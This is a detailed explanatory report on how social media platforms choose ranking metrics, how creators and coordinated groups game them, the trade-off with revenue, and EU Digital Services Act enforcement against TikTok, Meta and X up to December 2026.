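YouTube later demoted tabloid-style videos and added satisfaction surveys. By 2021 it counted watch time as "valued" only when viewers gave the video four or five stars. This history supports the sceptics' claim that a new metric will need correcting, but if YouTube's account is right, watch time was still better than clicks at bringing people back.

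### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between people over passive viewing. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, Wall Street Journal, 2021) used leaked documents to describe the internal points system. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or reshare 30. Further multipliers depended on the relationship between the people involved. A long quarrel between two friends could therefore earn as many points as a long, friendly conversation.

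Zuckerberg told investors that month that changes made in late 2017, including showing fewer viral videos, had cut time spent by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%. The drop shows Facebook was willing to give up some engagement, but it came before most of the MSI changes, so it doesn't measure their effect.

Facebook's own tests suggest that users benefited little. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating rose by 0.5% compared with a holdout group. The survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being, and other measures of satisfaction with the feed barely moved or didn't change significantly.

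According to Hagey and Horwitz, BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. Facebook's researchers also heard complaints from political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that negative posts had risen from half of its output to 80%, and blamed the algorithm. Those complaining had a stake in the ranking, and politics was changing for other reasons too. But Facebook's holdout tests could not have detected such a shift, because they miss changes in what people post.

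*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) may explain why replacement metrics can be gamed. In its model, a system reaches a valuable goal through an intermediate step, and the proxy mistakenly rewards that step with a twentieth of the goal's reward. If each trip to the goal takes 100 turns, pursuing the goal earns a hundredth of its reward per turn, while staying at the intermediate step earns a twentieth, five times as much. Similarly, comments can help build a worthwhile relationship, but a feed can collect them indefinitely without improving any relationship.

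Facebook corrected the formula in stages. In 2020 it reduced the weight of the "angry" reaction, once five times that of a like, to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and were no less active, according to the Washington Post's *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). In 2021 Facebook removed the weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts. But the replacement metric, meaningful social interactions (MSI), had itself become a target that limited other fixes. Hagey and Horwitz report that in 2020 Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend one such fix to all content if it materially reduced MSI.

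Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing since long before social media. Critics didn't need to claim that it was, since the change could reward divisive posts without having caused the divisions. One of the company's engineering executives added that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that Facebook had a team to find and reduce such problems. He or she largely accepted the sceptics' argument but treated gaming as a matter of routine maintenance.

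### Coordinated rating in Community Notes

Bridging makes some kinds of cheating harder, because even a thousand fake accounts can't get a note displayed if they all appear to be on one side. However, the algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, so a group could give its accounts misleading histories and then have them support the same note. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) simulated this on X's data in *Gaming Consensus*. Fewer than ten extra ratings could have lifted up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the display threshold. Notes with scores low enough to count as "not helpful" were not vulnerable. Selvam and colleagues estimate that ten ratings would cost about $30, mostly for phone accounts.

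Four of the researchers work on Community Notes, and X has added a defence they developed. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes and calculates a separate score from those solicited ratings. If this score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X withholds the note. With a 1% sample, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the estimated cost to roughly $3,000.

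Other safeguards recalculate scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, or require at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. BetaNews' *X uses 'robustness update' to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025) reports that in May 2025 X extended its detection of coordination to links between note writers and raters. The simulation tested the core algorithm without these safeguards, so 10.7% is not the share of weak notes that a group could get displayed on X today.

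A group can also try to keep accurate notes hidden. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's algorithm on simulated ratings. When about 20% of raters marked down every helpful note from one side, nearly all those notes disappeared, while notes from the other side were unaffected. If honest raters were polarized or chose which notes to rate according to their own bias, as few as 5% of raters could be enough. X's algorithm discards raters who often disagree with its results, but a large enough minority changes the results and so avoids being discarded.

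These percentages seem far larger than ten ratings because the simulated group attacks a whole class of notes, which takes far more people than attacking one note. X's data for June 2025 include 1.15 million people who had ever rated a note, and 5% of them would be about 58,000.

One case suggests that a handful of accounts can affect which notes stay visible. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* identified five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election. They voted down 97% of the corrective notes on 84 posts by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and other Conservative accounts, and an unusually high share of visible notes disappeared. Nobody has established who ran the accounts. It is also unclear how many notes would have disappeared anyway, because *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) finds that ratings polarize after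 a note appears. That study cannot separate bias, honest disagreement and coordination.

Most of X's defences stop bad notes from appearing but do little to help good ones appear. The sampling filter, for example, can only withhold notes, which adds to the large number that readers never see.

Notes can also fail without an organized attack. In June 2026 a false claim spread that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. Contributors wrote more than 50 notes correcting it, but none appeared, according to Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026). The notes had enough ratings, but the raters disagreed about them.

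X's volunteer contributors earn a "Rating Impact" score when their ratings match a note's final verdict, and new contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) warns that this may encourage people to rate as they expect others to, in which case the algorithm would find agreement partly because X rewards it.

### Report buttons and surveys

Reports are easy to manipulate because honest ones are rare. A 2022 Facebook analysis found that people used about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones, so a small organized group, or *brigade*, can supply much of the total. Under X's August 2026 weights, raising a post's predicted chance of a report from 0.005% to 0.1% would lower its score by about 0.22 points, enough to offset a 44-percentage-point rise in its predicted chance of a like. But X predicts reports separately for each viewer, so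 a brigade might mainly affect what its own members see.

Platforms can give less weight to users with a record of false reports, or send reported posts to human reviewers instead of demoting them automatically. LinkedIn uses reports to decide which posts its reviewers see first. Facebook found that negative reactions from a diverse set of people identified low-quality accounts well. Using this signal applies bridging to disapproval and makes a one-sided brigade less effective.

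| Signal | Who can manipulate it | How | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks, likes and comments | Creators and fake accounts | Exaggerated headlines, provocation, coordinated likes | Spam detection, quality terms |
| Watch time | Creators | Padding | Satisfaction surveys |
| Reports and blocks | Organized opponents | Mass reporting | Caps, trust scores, human review |
| Ratings from both camps | Organized groups | Accounts with misleading histories | Solicited ratings, coordination checks |
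| Sampled survey answers | Mainly the company | Choice of wording | Wording fixed in advance |
| Predicted survey answers | Creators and the ranking system | Features that the predictor overrates | Fresh survey answers |

Creators have little control over a random survey. At Kuaishou's rate of one survey per 200 views, if a creator recruited 1,000 people to watch a video, only about five of them would be surveyed. A company has much more control, because it chooses the wording. Facebook may have chosen its "good for the world" question as sound validation or to find public support for a demotion it had already planned. Publishing the wording and its purpose before the survey starts would make it easier to tell which.

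Random sampling offers less protection against gaming once a model predicts the survey answers. Meta's survey model uses predicted likes as an input, so a creator who attracts misleading likes to a video may also raise its predicted survey score. The ranking system can also favor videos whose scores the model overestimates, even if creators do nothing to cause the error.

### What slows the decay

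Keeping a metric secret offers limited protection against gaming. The Polish parties adapted without seeing Facebook's weights, presumably by watching which posts did well. Secrecy also excludes outsiders who might find flaws. Selvam and colleagues could study the weakness in Community Notes because X publishes the code and ratings. A platform could instead rotate among several measures of the same goal. Creators would then gain most reliably from whatever the measures have in common, which is more likely to be real quality. But rotation makes results harder to compare over time, and apparently no platform has published a test of it.

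Minimum levels for several metrics limit how much of one good a company can trade for another. In the example based on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, where the system maximizes revenue and engagement quality, requiring diversity and well-being to each stay at 4 or above would leave true value at about 19.7, compared with 14.1 without the rule. A company can enforce a minimum even on outcomes it can't predict for each post, for example by rejecting a set of changes if a long-term holdout survey shows that well-being has fallen too low.

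A company can check a survey predictor most directly by continuing to collect answers that it never uses to train the predictor. If predicted satisfaction keeps rising but satisfaction in these answers doesn't, the ranking is exploiting the predictor. Detecting a change of one percentage point in a satisfaction rate of 60% takes about 38,000 answers for each version of the ranking. At one answer per 10,000 views, each version needs 380 million views, which only very large platforms could collect quickly. The company also has to limit how often it uses the answers to choose between versions, because each choice selects partly for errors in the survey.

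## Whether healthier ranking costs revenue and growth

Even if nobody can game a signal, a company may think it can't afford to use it. Some people argue that every healthier ranking must cost money, because companies have spent years tuning their feeds for business value and pursuing any other aim would reduce it. Others reply that companies have tuned their feeds for what a two-week test can measure, so some improvements would cost nothing or even increase revenue.

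### The frontier between profit and benefit to users

Each possible ranking gives the company some amount of long-run profit and its users some amount of benefit. A ranking is on the *frontier* if no other ranking would raise either one without lowering the other. A company whose ranking is below the frontier can help its users without losing long-run profit.

Helping users can be cheap even for a company that already earns as much as it can. Suppose that profitability and benefit to the user are unrelated across posts, and that both follow a normal distribution. The frontier is then a quarter circle:

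(profit gain)² + (user gain)² = 1

Each gain is a share of the largest improvement that ranking could make over showing posts at random.

| Profit gain given up | Share of the possible user gain obtained |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 5% | 31% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 60% |

If profit changes smoothly with ranking, a small change from the most profitable ranking loses almost no profit, while a large change loses a lot. The most profitable posts may be worse for users than the average post. The most profitable ranking would then serve users less well, but a small change from it would still lose almost no profit.

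This makes the dispute hard to settle. If a test finds no cost, the platform may have been below the frontier, or the cost may have been too small to detect. A test that finds a cost also proves little, because even a badly tuned platform can make changes that lose money. The best evidence of free improvements would be a change that raised both long-run profit and an independent measure of users' benefit. If companies tried many different changes and never found one like that, the view that every improvement costs money would look much stronger. But companies tend to publish their successes, so free improvements probably look more common in the public record than they are.

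Platforms evidently do not maximize short-run engagement. According to Cunningham and colleagues, most already give substantial weight to measures of quality, partly to satisfy advertisers, regulators and app stores.

### Demoting posts that are "bad for the world"

In 2020 Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" in its surveys. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that when engineers used the model to demote posts, users saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary, the results were "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", and the team tried a different approach.

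The second version demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent. Facebook approved it. One would expect this result near the top of the curve, where a weak change keeps some of the benefit with little loss of engagement. But the newspaper account gives no effect sizes or test lengths, so outsiders can't tell how much benefit Facebook gave up or whether sessions would have recovered.

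A Facebook spokesman said that the company never makes a change to the feed solely because of its effect on time spent. Some objections inside the company were political. Two people with knowledge of the discussions said that Facebook limited a tool for demoting "hate bait", posts that provoke many hateful comments, because wider use would mainly have affected right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, disputed this and said that the tool could have unfairly penalized publishers for their commenters' behavior.

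### Hiding toxic posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed public evidence of a cost. The researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks of normal use, the extension began hiding toxic text from half of them, without notice, for six weeks. It hid text that a model predicted at least three in ten readers would find toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. This reduced the average toxicity of what those users saw by 73%.

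| | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of content hidden | 4.9% | 7.2% | 6.3% |
| Active time | −9.2% | No significant change | −6.8% |
| Posts and comments loaded, including hidden ones | −23% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Advertisements | −27% | −5.7% (significant only at the 10% level) | Not measured |

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used 2022 advertising prices to estimate that Facebook and Twitter lost $440 in revenue across all users during the experiment. At Facebook's price of $6.72 per thousand views, showing each person 2.3 fewer advertisements a day reduces daily revenue by about 1.5 cents per person. Facebook would have had to charge 37% more per advertisement to make up for the 27% drop. Advertisers might pay more to appear in a more civil feed, but the researchers doubt they would pay much more. Twitter's prices fell sharply after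 Elon Musk's takeover, when many advertisers worried about what their brands would appear beside, but by 2024 they were higher than before the takeover.

The Facebook result is surprisingly large. Hiding one item in twenty reduced the number of items people loaded by almost a quarter. The extension hid a greater share of items on Twitter, but the effect there was much weaker. Dropout doesn't seem to explain this, because about 11% of participants left and the rates in the two groups did not differ significantly. Participants also didn't switch to their phones, at least on Twitter, where they posted less from the mobile app too. Still, these were heavy desktop users, and six weeks is too short to rule out a later recovery.

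It is also unclear whether the treated users were better off. Their reported well-being did not change significantly, but only about half of participants answered the final survey. In a separate experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one. Swearing did not change the amount they wanted, and they found posts with swearing more entertaining. A platform that hides everything rude may therefore give up revenue to remove some posts that its users enjoy.

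A platform might recover some of the loss by hiding toxic posts from everyone. Treated users' own posts were 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, so other people's feeds would improve too. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of Twitter moderation* (2022) quotes an earlier study by Jiménez Durán, in which reporting hateful posts made the people attacked in them more active. He concluded that moderation slightly increases advertising revenue.

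### What court records show about teen safety

Court cases against Meta have revealed some of the company's own forecasts, although the ones that journalists and campaigners have reported are in users and minutes, not dollars. According to a campaign group's summary of a plaintiffs' brief that drew on internal documents, Meta's growth team had concluded by 2020 that making teenagers' accounts private by default would lose Instagram 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year (Tech Oversight Project, 2025). AllMind AI, an automated news service, reports another estimate from the brief, that the setting could have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day. If both are right, Meta would have prevented about 1,300 unwanted interactions in a year for each teenager it lost. Both figures reached the public through Meta's opponents, and the second needs particular caution because it comes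 from an automated summary.

In 2021, Meta nevertheless announced that accounts would be private by default for new US users under 16, according to Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026). Teenagers who already had accounts only got a notification encouraging them to switch. Meta apparently hasn't published how many teenagers it lost as a result, so the forecast remains untested.

George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified at the 2026 trial that fewer than 0.165% of teenagers had turned on Instagram's "Take a Break" reminders and then taken the suggested ten-minute break, and a later review put the share at 0.2%, according to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Meta Staffer Says 99% Of Teens Shunned Early Safety Tool*. He also said that Meta rejected a proposal to turn the reminders on by default because of its core metrics, according to Stanciuc's *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it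 opt-in* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *What Meta's $17-billion settlement revealed about the harms of social media* (2026) adds that Meta feared teenagers would spend less time on the app, although the project was meant to reduce that time.

Under cross-examination, Volichenko accepted that not every teenager would find the reminder useful, and Meta later turned it on by default for teenagers. But no ranking or design change can pass a test that counts its intended effect as a loss. The $17 billion settlement shows that such a test also leaves out legal risk. In *Meta Settles For $17bn In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial*, the consultancy Forrester notes that the penalty is only a fraction of Meta's value, but expects the required changes to reduce use over the long term.

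### Why some changes pay and others don't

Several ranking changes have increased engagement or caused no lasting loss. Facebook's clickbait protections raised activity over two years, YouTube's watch time recovered after it demoted tabloid-style videos, and engagement rose when Meta and Kuaishou ranked by predicted survey answers. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge raised time spent on X but lowered it on Facebook and Reddit. Stray and colleagues conclude that such rankings need not conflict with a business model based on engagement. The X result supports this, but their experiment measured time rather than revenue, and the losses on Facebook and Reddit are evidence against applying the conclusion to all platforms.

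The effect on revenue and growth depends largely on what the platform removes. Clickbait disappoints the people who click on it, so a feed with less of it gives them more reason to return. An insulting comment may be as gripping as it looks, so removing it takes away something that held people's attention, whether or not they are glad to have read it. This would explain why quality terms tend to make up for any revenue or growth they lose, while toxicity filters may not.

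The length of a test also matters, because a short one misses most of the users that a clickbait filter keeps. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that the loss of engagement stayed stable over the six weeks. Their treatment was also strong. It removed nearly three-quarters of the toxicity in a feed, which is closer to the version Facebook rejected than to the one it shipped.

Results also differ because companies judge changes by different metrics. Suppose a change makes people open an app on 21 days a month instead of 20, but for 9 minutes a day instead of 10. Daily active users rise by 5%, while time spent falls from 200 minutes a month to 189. A company that judges launches by retention would ship the change, but one that judges them by time spent would not. Revenue could rise or fall, depending on how many advertisements people see in those minutes and what advertisers pay for them.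 Companies don't always treat time spent as decisive. Facebook accepted a loss of about 5% of it around the start of 2018.

### How long a company would have to wait

A small improvement in retention can outweigh an immediate loss, but slowly. Suppose a change cuts each user's activity by 0.5% at once and lowers the share of users who leave each month from 2.00% to 1.95%. Among users who are there at the start, activity in month t is:

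Without the change: 100 × 0.98^(t − 1)

With the change: 99.5 × 0.9805^(t − 1)

The last column adds up the difference so far, in units where 100 is one month's activity at the start.

| Month | Activity without the change | Activity with the change | Cumulative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 99.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 90.4 | 90.2 | −2.1 |
| 12 | 80.1 | 80.1 | −2.5 |
| 23 | 64.1 | 64.5 | +0.3 |
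| 36 | 49.3 | 49.9 | +7.3 |

Monthly activity is higher with the change starting in month 11, but cumulative activity doesn't catch up until month 23. Over the whole time these users stay, the change raises total activity by about 2%. If the change lowered monthly departures only to 1.975%, half the improvement, cumulative activity would take 48 months to catch up.

Few companies would detect such a gain in an ordinary test. A company needs about 1.2 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2.00% and 1.95% in one month, at the usual 5% significance level. Managers with six-month goals would see only the loss, and they would be right to ask how anyone knew the improvement in retention would last two years. The example also assumes that revenue rises and falls with activity and that users who leave never return.

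### Competition and collective traps

A company that improves its feed alone may lose some of its users' time to rivals. In the toxicity experiment, treated users spent 1.8 more minutes a day, a rise of 22%, on 38 other websites where the extension hid nothing. Almost all of that increase went to other social media. The estimated losses on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube totaled about 2.3 minutes. The company therefore bears the loss, while competitors gain much of the time and other people benefit from more civil posts. If every platform made the same change, users would have fewer similar places to go.

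Unhappy users may stay on a service because everyone else does, even when they could move to a healthier one. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, call a product a trap if its active users would prefer it did not exist. They tested this by asking more than 1,000 American college students about four-week deactivations of TikTok and Instagram. The students' answers could lead to real offers of money, which gave them a reason to be truthful. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report the average answers in *Product market traps in social media*.

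| Choice, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivate alone (users) | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| Deactivate when others at the university are asked to as well (users) | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| Deactivate everyone taking part (users) | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Deactivate everyone taking part (users and non-users) | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

Users value access to the product while their friends are using it, but on average they would pay to have it gone for everybody. A company that looked only at the top row would miss this and conclude that its users value the product highly. Among users who would prefer a world without the platform, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok named fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

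The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, where the average payment was small and only 46% of users put a negative value on the platform. The TikTok answers aren't entirely consistent, since 60% of users put a negative value on it in the money questions but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. College students may care more than older adults about missing out, and giving up an app for a month on one campus is different from abolishing it. Some of the researchers founded a company, Nomo, that organizes collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the finding. Most importantly, the students judged whole platforms, and they might dislike being expected to post and reply even if the ranking were excellent.

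If the finding holds more widely, competition is less likely to reward healthier products. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company in this position can increase demand by making life worse for people who stay away, for example with notifications about what their friends are doing. But the trap also gives a large platform some room to adopt healthier ranking even if its competitors don't, because people who stay for their friends are unlikely to delete the app over a slightly less gripping feed, though they may spend less time on it.

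Voluntary remedies are therefore most plausible when they cost companies little, as weak demotions and clickbait filters do. Costlier ones, such as firm time limits, probably need a rule that binds competitors too. Bursztyn and colleagues favour rules aimed at particular features, including the default number and type of notifications, over broad bans for adults, because many of the students benefited from the platforms. A small tax on use might also help by shrinking the user base and so reducing the pressure to join, though it would hurt people who stay and enjoy the service. The Meta settlement doesn't meet the need for such rules for adults. The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, complains that it guarantees them no direct benefit.

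## Legal duties to disclose metrics, assess risks and open data

A rule that binds every platform works only if someone outside the companies can find out what their feeds optimize for. *Metric transparency* means telling the public, regulators or researchers which quantities a company optimizes and how this affects users. The European Union has gone furthest in requiring disclosure, mainly through its Digital Services Act (DSA). In the United States, outsiders have learned about these metrics mostly from leaks, lawsuits and voluntary releases.

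### What a company could disclose

A company that calls its algorithm transparent may have disclosed the signals in its value function but nothing else in the table.

| Disclosure | What an outsider can learn | How it could help someone game the system |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking signals | Whether the feed counts viewing time or survey answers at all | Shows which reactions to provoke |
| Weights | How many predicted likes make up for one predicted reply | Shows which reactions earn the most for the least effort |
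| Launch metrics | Whether a change that raises satisfaction but lowers visits would go live | Little for creators, though rivals learn the company's priorities |
| Results of experiments | What a change did to users | Little, unless they show which clickbait escapes a filter |

Of the details a platform could disclose, weights are the most useful to a manipulator. Suppose a creator on X could, with the same effort, raise the predicted probability of a like by ten percentage points or that of a link copy by one point. Under the August 2026 weights, the first change would add 0.05 to the post's score and the second 0.20. A list of signals would not reveal that difference, but the creator could probably discover it by trial and error, as the Polish parties did on Facebook.

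Launch decisions shape the whole product over several years, but nobody reading the ranking code would see the metrics behind them.

Experiment results offer the most public value for the least risk. They can show whether users are better off, and a spammer gains little from knowing that demoting some content raised retention. A useful disclosure duty would cover every experiment above a certain size, so that companies couldn't publish only their successes.

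### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022) places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces those duties. Reviglio and Fabbri (2024) call the act the first supranational regulation to address how transparent and controllable recommender systems are.

**Article 27** also applies to smaller platforms. Their terms and conditions must set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems, including "the criteria which are most significant", and explain the parameters' relative importance (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). The law firm Freshfields notes in *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* that platforms need not describe every parameter. A platform could probably comply by stating that viewing time matters more than likes, without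 saying how much more. Article 27 does not cover launch metrics.

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to elections, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, and platforms must consider how their recommender systems contribute to them. Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, such as testing and adapting the recommender, but lets companies choose their own metrics.

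Under **Article 37** of the DSA, each company pays an independent firm to audit its compliance every year. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor recommends corrections, and the company has a month to report how it will make them or why it won't. An auditor that hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, although the DSA bars auditors that have recently done related non-audit work for the company.

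**Article 38** gives users at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed of followed accounts would qualify, but so would a list of the most popular videos in the country, which still rewards engagement by ranking videos on everyone's activity instead of the user's own.

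**Article 40** gives regulators and approved researchers access to data, and **Article 42** requires the company to publish its risk assessment, its safeguards, the audit and its response to the audit. The company must publish these within three months of receiving the audit report, but can remove confidential information. The first assessments were due in August 2023 and only became public in November 2024, and a feed could have changed many times in between.

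### The case against TikTok's feed

TikTok's "For You" feed shows how these duties work in practice. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, such as videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of it the feed recommends. TikTok had identified some of the resulting risks in its own assessments, as Martin reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (2026). As safeguards, it had also started spreading similar videos apart, which it calls "dispersion", and given users a "not interested" button and a way to refresh their feeds.

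An auditor who doubted such safeguards could recommend, for example, that TikTok measure repeated exposure with and without dispersion. TikTok would then have to run the test or justify refusing. On 6 November 2026, the Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the DSA over both the assessment and the safeguards, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. It concluded that dispersion was ineffective, refreshing helped only briefly and the button stopped working after a while.

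The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* explains that the "not interested" button fails partly because the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than a user's express choice to see less of something. For example, a video's score might be 4 times the predicted chance that the user watches to the end, minus 3 times the predicted chance that the user presses "not interested".

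| Video | Chance of watching to the end | Chance of "not interested" | Score | Score without viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-loss video | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.30 | −0.90 |
| Travel video | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1.54 | −0.06 |

The feed ranks the weight-loss video first, although she is 15 times as likely to reject it. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal and rely more on explicit preferences, which would reverse the ranking.

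With this change, TikTok would know much less about most of its users, because few people use such controls. It could fill the gap with predicted survey answers, but if it trained the predictor on viewing time, it would still be relying on viewing time indirectly.

Commission officials said they obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. One official said they had not needed the exact algorithm. The officials keep their test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which means outsiders cannot yet judge how strong the evidence is. The Commission's public summary does not include any measurements of the effect on users' mental health.

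TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users direct control over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The company can now examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

TikTok may already have better evidence than either side has published. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which found that TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. If TikTok chose the group at random, comparing it with other users would show how well the changes worked. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. One death cannot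 establish what the withheld changes would have done, but it shows why withholding a protection is harder to defend than withholding an ordinary feature.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports that by early December 2026 the Commission had issued 20 preliminary findings under the DSA and fined three companies. The fines were €550 million for AliExpress, €200 million for Temu and €120 million for X. AliExpress and Temu are online shops, and X's fine concerned its advertising archive, researchers' access to data and misleading blue check marks. The Commission has not yet fined any company for how a social media feed ranks posts.

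| Company | Subject | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| X | Advertising archive, researcher access, check marks | Fine in December 2025, action plan on the first two accepted in July 2026 |
| X | Recommender systems, Grok and the spread of illegal content | Investigation since January 2026, still open |
| TikTok | Infinite scroll and other addictive features | Preliminary finding, 6 February 2026 |
| TikTok | The "For You" recommender | Preliminary finding, 6 November 2026 |
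| Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary finding, 10 July 2026 |
| Meta | Reporting of illegal content and appeals | Binding commitments, 30 November 2026 |

In the February case, the Commission argued that TikTok's endless supply of new videos can put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The article also cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. At that revenue, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion.

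The July finding against Meta covers autoplay, infinite scroll, notifications and personalized recommendations. According to Radio Svoboda's *Єврокомісія попередньо встановила, що соцмережі Meta «викликають звикання» й порушують закони ЄС* ("The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's social networks are addictive and break EU law"), the Commission believes Meta disregarded available data on how long minors use its apps at night. It also found that the default time-management tools don't meaningfully reduce use and that teenagers can easily switch them off. Meta's spokesman disagreed, saying the findings didn't properly account for the company's measures to protect teenagers, such as Teen Accounts.

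The European Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make recommendations "less engagement-driven", Erkul Dayanç reports in *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act* (2026). Anyone can check whether autoplay is off, but checking whether a ranking has become less engagement-driven requires either its weights or a test that the Commission and Meta both accept.

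Meta's binding commitments of November cover reporting and appeals, not ranking. Users will be able to report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and to explain their appeals. A separate part of the investigation, on the visibility of political content, is continuing, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

Critics call the Commission hesitant. It replies that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services rather than fines. That answer is reasonable, but so far there is little evidence that the DSA has made recommenders better. No platform has publicly reported how users fared after a ranking change that the Commission required, and apparently no independent study has measured this.

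### What researchers can obtain

*Regulating high-reach AI* notes that platforms' terms of service used to obstruct independent research on the risks of social media. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act now gives researchers two ways to get data despite those terms. Eligible researchers can get public data, such as posts and their visible like counts. Vetted researchers can also apply for internal data through the national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base. Vetted researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge, and their project must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them.

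The Commission's detailed rules for vetted access, set in a *delegated act*, took effect in October 2025. Their examples of what researchers might request include data on recommendations and the results of A/B tests. A researcher could therefore ask TikTok how its 10% control group compared with other users. The company can request changes to such an application if the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security, and a company could probably describe almost any internal experiment as a trade secret.

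The public record so far mostly covers disputes over access to data, not findings made with the data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data. The fine against X partly concerned the same duty. X has since promised to provide free access through an *API*, an interface that lets software request data directly, and to stop forbidding eligible researchers to collect public posts automatically (Pala, 2026, *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches*). It will also repair its advertising archive, where searches could take up to 200 seconds (dawn.fi, 2026, *X taipui EU:n ehtoihin sakkojen jälkeen*, "X gave in to the EU's terms after fines").

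The EU's Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, considered X's plan and its audit measures insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway after clarifying several points, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. X had six months to carry it out, so results should be visible in early 2027. An external auditor will then assess them, and X must follow any recommendations in full.

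Even good access to public posts shows what people wrote and how many others liked it, but not which posts the feed showed to whom or which it left out. Milli's team had to collect that information through a browser extension. Verfassungsblog (2023) predicted that researchers' work would help auditors as well as the public, which is plausible once researchers have internal data. Apparently nobody has yet used vetted researcher access to publish a measurement of how a ranking change affects users.

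### How informative the reports are

A company writes its own risk assessment, so it decides which parts of its service to examine. Vergnolle found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) that X's three annual reports never mention Grok as a risk, even though X had built it into the platform. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to produce sexualized images of real people, including at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. One of X's reports had classed the spread of such material as a low risk.

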